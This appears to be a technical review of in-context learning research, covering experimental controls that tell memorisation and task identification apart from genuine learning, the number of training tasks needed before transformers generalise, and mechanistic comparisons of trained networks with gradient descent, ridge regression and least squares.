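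Copying is another shortcut, and *From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes a design that rules it out. Each prompt uses made-up word endings to mark two features with two values each. It shows three of the four combinations, and the model must produce the fourth on a new word. Suppose "ka" and "mo" mark singular and plural, and "ti" and "lu" mark past and future. The prompt shows words ending in "kati", "kalu" and "moti", and the answer must end in "molu". That ending appears nowhere in the prompt, and the endings change every time, so the model cannot copy it or recall it from an earlier prompt.

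### Comparison with classical learners

Another way to judge whether a prompted model learns is to compare it with algorithms that certainly do. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5, on nine tasks with newly generated data. Most tasks were yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols, such as whether a string contains an even number of zeros. Each prompt contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions.

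Several controls test for specific shortcuts. To detect memorised answers, de Wynter mislabelled 5% of the items at random. A model that had learned the rule should then score about 95%, and a much higher score would suggest it had seen the answers. The highest score was 96%, well within chance variation. To test the effect of wording, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started very low, but with enough examples it nearly matched accuracy with real instructions, so the models were using information from the examples.

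A third control made the test strings less and less like the examples. Accuracy generally declined, about three times as steeply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning as when it contained only examples. For most tasks, the unfamiliar strings were also longer. In the reversal task, where the second half of a string should mirror the first, the average length rose from 86 to 567 characters. Some of the decline may therefore come from difficulty with long inputs, even where the model had the right rule.

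For five tasks, de Wynter also trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, a small neural network and a decision tree, which classifies an item through a series of simple questions. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The first column of figures shows the language models' average accuracy with the best prompt for each task.

| Task | Language models, average | Best language model | Best classical learner |
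| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even number of zeros | 80 | 90 | 95 (neural network) |
| Contains a given pattern | 94 | 96 | 87 (nearest neighbour) |
| Second half mirrors the first | 61 | 77 | 72 (nearest neighbour) |
| Result of stack operations | 73 | 92 | 72 (nearest neighbour) |
| Vending machine balance | 81 | 94 | 84 (decision tree) |

The classical learners beat the average language model on three of the five tasks, and the best language model beat the classical learners on four. We can conclude little from either result because the two sides had different information. The classical learners trained on 2,000 examples, at least twenty times as many as any prompt contained, but they had no description of the task, which the best prompts included. A fair test of learning from examples would give both sides the same 100 strings and no description.

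de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is formally a kind of learning but not a robust one. An experiment with GPT-4o supports the doubts about robustness. When all the examples in the prompt had the same label, average accuracy was at least as high as with the usual mixture, although such examples reveal very little about where one class ends and the other begins. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, however, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expects them to do better. The study therefore says little about the limits of current models.

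### Same examples in the same order

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a more even comparison by giving the same examples in the same order to a prompted model and to a fine-tuned copy of it. Fine-tuning means training a model's weights further on new data. Each input was a point on a grid, written as a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line divided the grid into two classes with the meaningless names "Baz" and "Rud", and the angle of the line changed from task to task. The researchers then tested each model on all 10,000 points.

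With up to 200 examples per class, the prompted and fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached similar accuracy at a similar pace, but they made different mistakes. The prompted model tended to place the dividing line too close to the diagonal, as if the task were to decide which of the two numbers is larger. Its line was too steep when the true angle was 30 degrees and too shallow when it was 60 degrees. The fine-tuned model had a weaker form of this bias. The prompted model therefore learned boundaries from its examples, but a comparison it probably knew from pretraining influenced where it placed them. If the experiment had used only the 45-degree line, recognising that familiar comparison would have looked like learning a boundary from the examples.

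The order of the examples also mattered. When the labels strictly alternated, the prompted model continued the alternation and gave the same answer for every point on the grid, including points whose correct label was in the prompt. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. An experimenter who alternates the classes to balance them could therefore wrongly conclude that a model cannot learn a task that it learns easily when the examples are in random order.

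### Matching on memorisation

Even when two methods train on the same data, one may do better on new problems only because it memorised its training examples better. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares methods at points in training where they solve about the same share of the original problems.

The experiment used 64 programming problems and a model with 4 billion parameters. One copy of the model was trained on reference solutions, and another was rewarded for programs that passed the tests. A third had frozen weights and was given one solved problem in the prompt. Each copy was then tested on problems increasingly different from the original ones. The table gives the percentage solved. The two trained copies were matched at about 60% on the original problems.

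| Method | Original problem | Same problem in another programming language | Same problem with a new story | Different problem of the same type | Unrelated problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Training on solutions | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Training on reward | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| Solved problem in the prompt | 65 | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |

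Training on solutions and training on reward look equal on the original problems but differ in every other column. The advantage of training on reward for the two most distant kinds of problem is less certain, because it disappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained on 256 problems instead of 64.

In the first three columns, the prompt contained a solution to the same problem the prompted model had to solve, so the model only had to recognise the match and adapt the program. Its 63% on problems with a new story is therefore less impressive as transfer than it looks. When the example solved a different problem, the model did worse than with no example, which is good evidence that it had been reusing the solution. The drop is weak evidence about whether the model can learn in context, because a single solved problem contains little that would help with a different one. The prompted model also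 has no training run from which to pick a matching point, so its 65% is what the example produced.

### Contaminated test sets

Public benchmarks often end up in pretraining text, answers included. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found that adding examples from a dataset to the prompt usually made models recall more of that dataset, and that examples without labels were the most effective at this. When examples improved performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with the amount recalled. Accuracy can therefore rise with more examples even if the model learns nothing from them, although the correlation does not prove that recall caused the improvement.

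Relabelling only partly solves the problem of memorised answers. A model that has memorised a review as positive can still give that answer when the prompt's labels are random, which will look like task identification. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", the model still has to work out which one means positive, but it can recall the review's sentiment instead of inferring it from the text. Private messages and newly generated strings avoid this problem because their answers cannot have been in the training data.

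### When a model fails for another reason

A low score may reflect answers in the wrong format rather than a failure to learn the task. In one of de Wynter's maze tasks, which has yes-or-no answers, average accuracy with bare examples rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with a hundred. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 9% score must be due mostly to wrongly formatted answers, which counted as errors. Up to 41 of the 68 points gained could therefore come from learning how to answer rather than learning about mazes. Scoring wrongly formatted answers separately would show how much of the gain came from each.

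Small models also fail relabelling tests when they cannot do the underlying task. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, many of the smaller models were barely better than guessing at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even with correct labels. Random labels could hardly lower their accuracy, so the lack of a drop was not evidence that they relied on pretraining. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance on a similar task with "foo" and "bar" as labels, while the 540-billion-parameter model did well. The smaller models may have failed to learn the labels, or learned them but failed to judge the sentences. The second explanation is more likely, because the same models did better than chance on film reviews with the same two labels.

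## How many training tasks separate memorising from learning

Researchers who train a small network from scratch, rather than test a finished language model, can choose how many tasks it sees. They can train copies on 2, 4, 8 or more tasks, give each copy the same total amount of data, and test them all on new tasks. A network that matches new tasks to ones it has memorised should do badly unless a memorised task is close to the new one, while a network that has learned a procedure for learning should do well even when none is close.

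In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues ran this test on linear regression, where they could calculate the best possible predictions for both kinds of network.

### Two ideal predictors

In their experiment, a task is a list w of eight numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An input x is another list of eight such numbers, and its target is

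y = w·x + ε

where w·x multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products, and ε is random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models. It reads a sequence of 16 inputs with their targets, and predicts each target from the pairs before it. It never sees w. The training set contains M different values of w, and every sequence uses one of them with fresh inputs and fresh noise.

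One ideal predictor knows the M training tasks and assumes that one of them produced the examples. Its estimate of w is a weighted average of the training tasks w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The sum over j covers the examples so far, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator. It is the regression version of the memorising predictor described earlier, so it is a case of task identification.

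The other ideal predictor can fit any task. It is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their targets, and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, this would be an ordinary least-squares fit. The term pulls the estimate towards zero, which is the best correction for noise when w comes from the normal distribution above.

The two predictors can give very different estimates even in one dimension. Suppose the training tasks are w = +1 and w = −1, the new task is w = 0.5, and the noise variance is again 0.25. The first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The task +1 misses the target by 0.5 and the task −1 misses it by 1.5, so their weights are in the ratio e^(−0.5) to e^(−4.5), or about 55 to 1. The memorising predictor therefore estimates w as (55 − 1)/(55 + 1), or about 0.96. Ridge regression estimates 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

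After ten such examples, the memorising predictor estimates about 1.00 and ridge regression estimates 5/10.25, or about 0.49. The extra examples have made the memorising predictor more certain and slightly less accurate. On a training task, the memorising predictor is the more accurate of the two. If the first example is x = 1, y = 1, it estimates 0.999 and ridge regression estimates only 0.80. A network that behaves like ridge regression therefore has a higher training loss than one that memorises.

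### Between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks

To see which predictor the network resembled, Raventós and colleagues measured the average squared difference between its predictions f(Sₖ) and those of each ideal predictor, ŷₖ:

Δ = E[ (1/KD) Σₖ (f(Sₖ) − ŷₖ)² ]

Sₖ is the input up to and including the kth question, K = 16 is the sequence length, D = 8 is the number of dimensions, and E averages over sequences. They calculated Δ separately on training tasks and on new tasks.

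Each network trained on 128 million sequences. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, the networks moved towards ridge regression. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression once its stored tasks are dense enough, but this takes many more tasks than it did for the networks.

When the total data is fixed, networks trained on more tasks get less practice on each one. With 64 tasks, each gets 2 million sequences, while with 32,768 tasks each gets about 3,900. The networks with many tasks might therefore have failed to memorise them only because they had too little practice on each.

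Raventós and colleagues therefore kept the number of tasks fixed and used larger batches to double, then quadruple, the number of training sequences. If too little training were the explanation, more sequences should have moved every network towards the memorising predictor. They did so with up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but with 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more they moved the network closer to ridge regression. Training for twice as many steps instead gave the same threshold.

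They also trained a smaller network for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. With few tasks, this network came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then drifted away. The time of closest approach grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks, up to 2¹⁰ tasks. Above that, the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended.

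To test whether the network above the threshold still stores its training tasks, but only approximately, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored task in the memorising predictor with a range of similar tasks. They chose the width of the range that worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better than this predictor. They also tested the network on tasks halfway between two training tasks. With 2⁵ training tasks it did no better than the memorising predictor, and with 2¹⁵ it did as well as ridge regression.

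### What the threshold depends on

The threshold depends on both the problem and the network. In regression with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. The threshold therefore roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks evenly grows exponentially with dimension. This slow growth makes the control more informative in higher dimensions. With 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all three, while the memorising predictor fell further behind as the dimension rose.

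The theory of linear attention, a simplified transformer that mathematicians can analyse exactly, also gives a threshold proportional to dimension, but a far lower one. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a sharp transition where the number of training tasks equals the number of dimensions, whichever tasks the researcher tests. A linear attention network has much less room to store tasks than the transformers in the experiments.

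Storage capacity matters in ordinary transformers too. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the number of training tasks it needed before it generalised, though widening the larger network had no effect. Weight decay lowered this threshold but also worsened performance. "At least 2¹⁴ tasks" is therefore not a usable rule for other networks.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* offers a formula for this competition. It gives the log odds that a network behaves like the memorising predictor M and not like the generalising predictor G, which in regression is ridge regression:

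η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower M's training loss is than G's. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data that each one needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. Adding tasks makes M more complex, because it has to list them all, and this favours G. More training increases the first term, which favours M. With only these three constants fitted, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions. Wider networks had a smaller fitted β, and so a weaker preference for the simpler predictor.

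### Many tasks of the same kind

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, excluded part of the task space from training. Each task was a list of ten numbers whose squares sum to 1, which makes it a point on a sphere. They trained each network only on tasks within an angle φ of one fixed point and tested it on tasks from the whole sphere.

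When φ was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on tasks from the part of the sphere they had trained on. Above about 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the centre of the training region. With noisy targets, the transition happened at about 135 degrees. An ideal predictor that assumes every task lies in the training region cannot give an estimate outside it, so the networks above the transition were not simply identifying tasks from that region.

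The share of the sphere covered doesn't alone determine the angle at which the transition occurs. In ten dimensions, a region of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere, so the network had to extend its procedure only to a small remainder. In three dimensions, the same angle covers 75%, but the transition stayed near 120 degrees.

Goddard and colleagues then varied the angle together with the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on all new tasks. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow region solved new tasks from that region but failed elsewhere. Only networks trained on many widely spread tasks solved new tasks everywhere. The number of tasks can therefore overstate how varied a training set is.

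A single closely related task can matter more than the number of training tasks. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 1 to 16 integer tasks, such as addition and reversing digits, for a fixed number of steps. They then fine-tuned each model on twenty examples of a new task, giving the number before n. Accuracy was 0.3% after training on four tasks and 72% after training on eight. But the eight included giving the number after n, and without that task accuracy fell to 17%. After training on sixteen tasks, accuracy was only 21%. Doubling the training raised this to 36%, so reduced practice per task explains part of the drop. These results don't measure in-context learning, because fine-tuning changes the weights, but a closely related task can confound a sweep over contexts in the same way.

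The design also works for interactive environments. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) varied the diversity of simulated cart-pole systems, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, while keeping the training data at 25.6 million time steps. Far fewer tasks are available for in-context reinforcement learning on robot tasks. *Vintix* (2025) describes an agent trained on 87 tasks that improved by trial and error on some new ones but could not yet handle significantly different tasks. The paper suggests that the task set was too small. But without a sweep, the agent may equally have failed because the tasks were too unlike one another.

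### From handwritten digits to clothing

Regression networks only have to generalise from one linear rule to another. Kirsch and colleagues wanted a network that could learn from entirely different datasets, so they made thousands of training tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they drew a random matrix, multiplied every picture by it to scramble the pixels, and shuffled which label went with which digit. They then trained a transformer, GPICL (general-purpose in-context learner), to predict the label of the next picture from a series of scrambled pictures and their labels.

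They compared the model's accuracy at the start and end of a sequence to tell apart the memorisation, task identification and general learning phases. In the general learning phase, accuracy rose within a sequence even on new scrambles of the digits and on pictures of clothing. This phase needed at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and a large enough network. An ordinary classifier, which saw one picture and no examples, never reached it. The number of tasks it could fit grew only in proportion to its size, as expected if it had to store each task.

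The table gives the percentage accuracy of GPICL and other methods after meta-training on scrambled digits. Each method saw 99 examples from a new task and predicted the label of a hundredth. All the datasets have ten classes, so guessing gives 10%.

| Method | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
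| Gradient descent (SGD) | 70 | 51 | 38 | 15 | 10 |
| MAML | 54 | 48 | 36 | 17 | 11 |
| VSML | 79 | 68 | 55 | 24 | 17 |
| LSTM | 25 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| GPICL | 74 | 62 | 53 | 19 | 15 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is an ordinary learning algorithm with no meta-training, and it updated the weights once after each example. VSML learns in context like GPICL, but it has built-in weight sharing that helps it generalise. The LSTM is a recurrent network with a much smaller memory.

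The clothing result is strong evidence against task identification. GPICL's meta-training included no clothing, yet it reached 62% and did as well as a network that Kirsch and colleagues had meta-trained on clothing. GPICL may still have learned something simple, such as copying the labels of the most similar examples. That would count as a learning procedure, and it would work on both digits and clothing because multiplying pictures by a random matrix roughly preserves the distances between them. Beating SGD is less impressive, because a single pass over 99 examples is a hard test for gradient descent.

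The weak scores on CIFAR10 and SVHN have at least two possible explanations. GPICL's procedure may suit only simple pictures on plain backgrounds, like those it trained on. Or 99 scrambled photographs may contain too little information for any general method, which SGD's scores of 15% and 10% on these datasets support. VSML scored 24% on CIFAR10, however, so a learner can do better than GPICL did. Meta-training a network on scrambled photographs would help to separate the explanations, as meta-training one on clothing did. If the new network also scored about 20%, too little information in the examples would be the more likely explanation.

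Kirsch and colleagues tried giving GPICL better inputs by passing the pictures through an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then scrambling the resulting features. GPICL, still meta-trained only on digits, reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR10 with 100 examples. Its procedure can therefore work on photographs if the inputs already separate the classes well. But much of that accuracy comes from the image network's earlier training on photographs, so the result is weak evidence of what GPICL could learn from raw pixels.

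A network can also fail at high task counts because it hasn't trained for long enough. GPICL's training loss often stayed almost flat for a long time, in one case about 35,000 steps, before dropping sharply. More tasks lengthened this plateau and larger batches shortened it. Some networks were still on the plateau after 50,000 steps, and a researcher who stopped there could wrongly conclude that too many tasks prevent learning. Using the same label order in a fraction of each batch removed the plateau. The network first memorised that order and then generalised.

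### Whether the ability lasts

A network that learns in context halfway through training may not do so at the end. If the same labels keep recurring, it can store them in its weights and stop using the examples. Researchers call this in-weight learning. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, describe the competition with a simple model:

f = α g + (1 − α) h

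Here g predicts from the question alone, h predicts from the labelled examples, and α is between 0 and 1 and can differ for every input. Training pushes α towards whichever predictor makes fewer errors on that input. The error of g falls as the network sees more data about a class, while irrelevant examples in the context keep the error of h above some minimum. The network should therefore rely on in-context learning for rare classes and on what it has stored for common ones.

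Chan and colleagues tested this on small transformers with five common classes and five rare ones. At test time they shifted the labels, so the labels memorised in training were always wrong and only the context gave the right ones. As the training set grew, the networks lost the ability to follow the context, and they lost it sooner for common classes. With 95 rare classes, the networks kept this ability with larger training sets but still lost it eventually. When the inputs were noisy enough to make memorising unreliable, they kept it at every training set size.

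A similar effect appeared in Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model was fine-tuned on eight statements about where people live, then given prompts that placed the same people in other cities. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city.

The strategy that replaces in-context learning during training may still depend on the context. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with a permanent label. Every sequence contained two labelled characters and a third for the network to label, which belonged to the same class as one of the two. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the network at first gave the swapped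 label, but later in training it gave the label it had stored.

The network still used the context to narrow the choice to two labels, and it used its weights to choose between them. It did barely better than chance when the right label was missing from the context, but it answered correctly when that label was present and attached to the wrong character. A no-context baseline would not reveal this mix of context and recall, because removing the examples would still ruin the network's accuracy.

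The two strategies also helped each other. When Singh and colleagues randomised the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network learned it much more slowly. Kirsch and colleagues' partly fixed label order had a similar benefit. Singh and colleagues also made in-context learning last by putting the exact picture from the question into the context, which made matching pictures easier and removed the advantage of stored labels. This also kept in-context learning from fading in a 12-layer network during the training they ran.

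When the supply of training tasks is endless, memorising them doesn't help the network. In its main experiments, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) used new classes in every context, about 410 million sets in all. It therefore needed a separate experiment, in which memorising was possible, to study fading.

With a finite number of training tasks, how long the ability to learn new ones lasts depends on that number. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a finite set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Below about 94 chains, the networks memorised the chains and never learned to estimate the transition probabilities of a new one. Between about 94 and 7,000, they learned to do this but later went back to memorising. Above about 7,000,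 Gibson and colleagues expect the general ability to last indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on whether the network learns the general procedure before it memorises the chains. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the general procedure takes about the same time to form however many there are. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general procedure, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the network each chain's identity. Near 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either learned the general procedure early or never did, so a single training run there is poor evidence. Their tracing of the networks' internal circuits also supports a distinction between the two strategies.

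The upper threshold appears to be a limit on storage. Like the one that Raventós and colleagues found, it marks the point where more training stops favouring the training tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives exact formulas for a much simpler one-layer linear network, giving the error on training tasks and on new tasks at every point in training, including the limit of infinite training.

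It is less certain that the ability can last forever. In the urn-drawing problem of *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, networks drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, contrary to Raventós and colleagues' claim that they only move closer to the general solution. The two studies used different problems, so each may be right about its own. The urn experiments also showed that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, and the formula allows this time to become infinite when the two predictors almost coincide. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated their figure of 7,000 from how long networks with fewer chains took to memorise. Extrapolating from the share of chains memorised gave about 5,000. No training run can confirm that a network will never memorise, but in any run of practical length, a very slow drift would look the same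 as a permanent ability.

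## Comparing a trained network with known learning algorithms

Raventós and colleagues measured how far their networks were from two ideal predictors, and other researchers have used the same kind of comparison to investigate which algorithm a trained network runs. The weakest evidence is that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs on the same data, since two quite different algorithms can also do this. Stronger evidence is that the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, contain the intermediate quantities that the algorithm would compute. The strongest evidence comes from altering one of those quantities inside the network and checking that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. In very small networks, researchers can also identify the algorithm directly from the weights.

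Even the strongest evidence only identifies the algorithm. That algorithm may turn out to be a procedure for recognising stored tasks.

### A gradient step in one attention layer

Transformers move information between positions in their input through attention layers. For each position, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one position's query by the keys of the others to get scores, then adds up the values weighted by those scores. Ordinary transformers first pass the scores through the softmax function, which makes them positive and sum to 1, but linear attention skips this step.

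As von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), one linear attention layer can reproduce one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. Suppose the context holds N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the aim is to fit a matrix W that predicts y as Wx. The error is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

and a gradient step of size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

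If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x\* after this step is

ΔW x\* = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x\*)

The right-hand side is also the output of a linear attention layer with x\* as the query, the inputs xᵢ as the keys, and the targets yᵢ multiplied by η/N as the values. The layer outputs the prediction that the changed W would have given, without computing ΔW or changing any weights.

For the examples (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, one gradient step moves W from 0 to (0.2/2) × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so the prediction for x\* = 3 is 3. The attention layer computes the scores 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, uses them to weight the y values, which gives 2×3 + 4×6 = 30, and multiplies by 0.1 to get the same prediction, 3. The correct answer is 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway from 0 to the correct answer.

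Later layers can take more gradient steps. Each layer also subtracts from every target the part its step accounts for, so the targets 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The next layer takes a gradient step on these remainders, which raises the prediction to 4.5.

### What training finds

This algebra shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs. They drew new tasks at every training step, so there was no fixed list to memorise. On 10,000 further tasks, the layer's predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient descent step with a tuned step size. Its weights also matched the constructed weights after a correction for scale, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights had the same error as either. These results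 are very strong evidence that this small network learned to perform a step of gradient descent.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues modified the algorithm so that it also transforms the inputs at each step, which speeds up gradient descent. For two layers with shared weights, they tuned only a step size and one extra constant. For five layers with separate weights, they tuned both for every layer, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the error. Each extra setting makes a match weaker evidence, because a more flexible algorithm can be fitted to more networks.

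In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary transformers on eight-dimensional regression and compared their predictions with those of several textbook methods. On noiseless data, a 16-layer network most closely matched ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples. The squared difference between their predictions was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest-neighbour prediction and a single gradient step matched the network much less closely.

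The comparison is most informative with fewer than eight examples, because infinitely many weight vectors then fit the examples exactly. A network could therefore fit every example and still differ from least squares in its prediction for a new input. By convention, least squares uses the shortest of these vectors, and the network's predictions consistently matched the ones that vector gives.

The best match also depended on the size of the network. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. A finding that transformers learn a particular algorithm may therefore hold only for networks of one size.

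Gradient descent that starts from zero and takes enough small steps ends at the same minimum-norm solution as least squares, so the two are not necessarily competing explanations of a network's behavior. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can take gradient steps and can also update the exact ridge solution one example at a time. A deep network could be using either method, and its final outputs would look the same.

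### Why a Bayes-optimal match does not settle the question

When Akyürek and colleagues added noise, the trained network most closely matched ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² that of the true weights. When they varied the two variances, the best-fitting penalty changed with the ratio. Ridge regression with this penalty is Bayes-optimal for these tasks, meaning that no other predictor has a lower expected error on them.

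But Bayes-optimal behaviour can be either task identification or learning, depending on the training tasks. For a finite list of tasks, the optimal predictor is the memorising predictor described earlier, which identifies the task. If the weight vector is instead drawn afresh for each task from a normal distribution, the optimal predictor is ridge regression, which can learn any linear rule from enough examples. Training to reduce prediction error pushes a network towards the optimal predictor in both cases. A close match on the training distribution therefore shows that training went well, but not whether the network is identifying tasks or learning them. The same is true for agents that take actions.

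Gibson and colleagues trained some networks on only a few Markov chains. These networks matched the optimal predictor's error on the training chains but failed on new ones, so a test on the training chains alone would have made them look like ideal learners.

### Reading the intermediate quantities

To look beyond a trained transformer's outputs, Akyürek and colleagues searched its activations for two quantities. One was XᵀY, which multiplies each input by its target and adds up the results. This sum appears in the gradient step above and in the formula for ridge regression. The other was the least-squares weight vector. They froze the transformer and trained a small second network, called a probe, to calculate each quantity from the activations of a single layer.

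On four-dimensional problems, the probes could recover XᵀY from about layer 7 and the weight vector from about layer 12. An algorithm that computes the weight vector from XᵀY would produce the two in this order. Because a probe may succeed by doing the calculation itself, the researchers also probed a transformer trained on tasks that all had the same weight vector, which required no in-context learning. Probes of this transformer did significantly worse.

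The probes show that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it. They also don't show whether it takes gradient steps or solves the equations directly, since both methods involve XᵀY and end with a weight vector. The probes needed a nonlinear calculation to read these quantities well, whereas the theoretical constructions store them in a simpler form.

Von Oswald and colleagues found more specific evidence inside the network. Their construction needs each input and its target in the same position, but most applications put them in consecutive positions. Given data in consecutive positions, a two-layer transformer matched one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before its error dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive only to the next position. We would expect this if the first layer joins each input to its target and the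 second takes the gradient step.

### Swapping the task vector

Gibson and colleagues compared two-layer transformers with four ideal predictors and also altered a quantity inside the networks. The transformers read sequences built from ten possible symbols, and a single Markov chain produced each sequence.

| | Uses how often each symbol occurs | Uses which symbol follows which |
| --- | --- | --- |
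| Generalising | Predicts each symbol at its rate in the sequence | Estimates the chain's transition probabilities from the sequence |
| Memorising | Uses the rates to identify a stored chain | Uses the pairs to identify a stored chain |

Each predictor corresponds to a phase that networks can pass through in training. All the networks began by predicting from symbol rates. Those trained on few chains then identified stored chains, at first from symbol rates and gradually from symbol pairs. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to estimating transition probabilities.

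To find the mechanism behind each phase, Gibson and colleagues disabled the connections between parts of the network one at a time, replacing each connection's signal with its average, and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks that estimated transition probabilities used an induction head. The first attention layer records the previous symbol at each position, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves the symbols that followed them.

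Networks that identified chains from pairs used a different mechanism, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The function λ turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a list of numbers. The second attention layer averages these lists into a single task vector φ. The last part of the network, ψ, combines φ with the current symbol sₙ to predict the next one.

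If this account is right, replacing φ should make the network predict as if its input came from another chain. Gibson and colleagues saved the task vectors from a sequence produced by chain B and inserted them while the network processed a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted what chain B would produce after the current symbol of the A sequence. This intervention, usually called patching, shows that the later part of the network gets its information about the chain from φ.

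Patching would work whether φ held transition probabilities estimated from the sequence or only a code for one of the stored chains, so the researchers trained simple decoders on the task vectors to find out which. When the number of chains was small enough for the width of the network, the decoders recovered the chain's identity well. They recovered the transition statistics less well from the task vectors than from vectors trained purely to tell chains apart. This is good evidence that these networks were identifying tasks.

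A task recognition head can also generalise to new chains. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that had this mechanism and could not form an induction head. When they trained it on enough chains with a large enough task vector (about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of symbols), it predicted new chains almost optimally. Finding a task vector in a network therefore does not show that the network only recognises stored tasks. The same ambiguity applies to large language models, where other researchers have proposed task vectors as a mechanism.

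### Outside the training mixture

Algorithms that agree on the training tasks usually disagree on some other inputs, so unfamiliar inputs are a stricter test of whether a network matches an algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their single layer on inputs between −1 and 1. When they widened this range, the errors of the layer and of gradient descent rose quickly together. A step size tuned for small inputs is too large for big ones and makes gradient descent overshoot. The layer's failure supports the match because gradient descent fails in the same way. Five-layer networks with separate weights in each layer followed their reference algorithm less closely on inputs far outside the training range.

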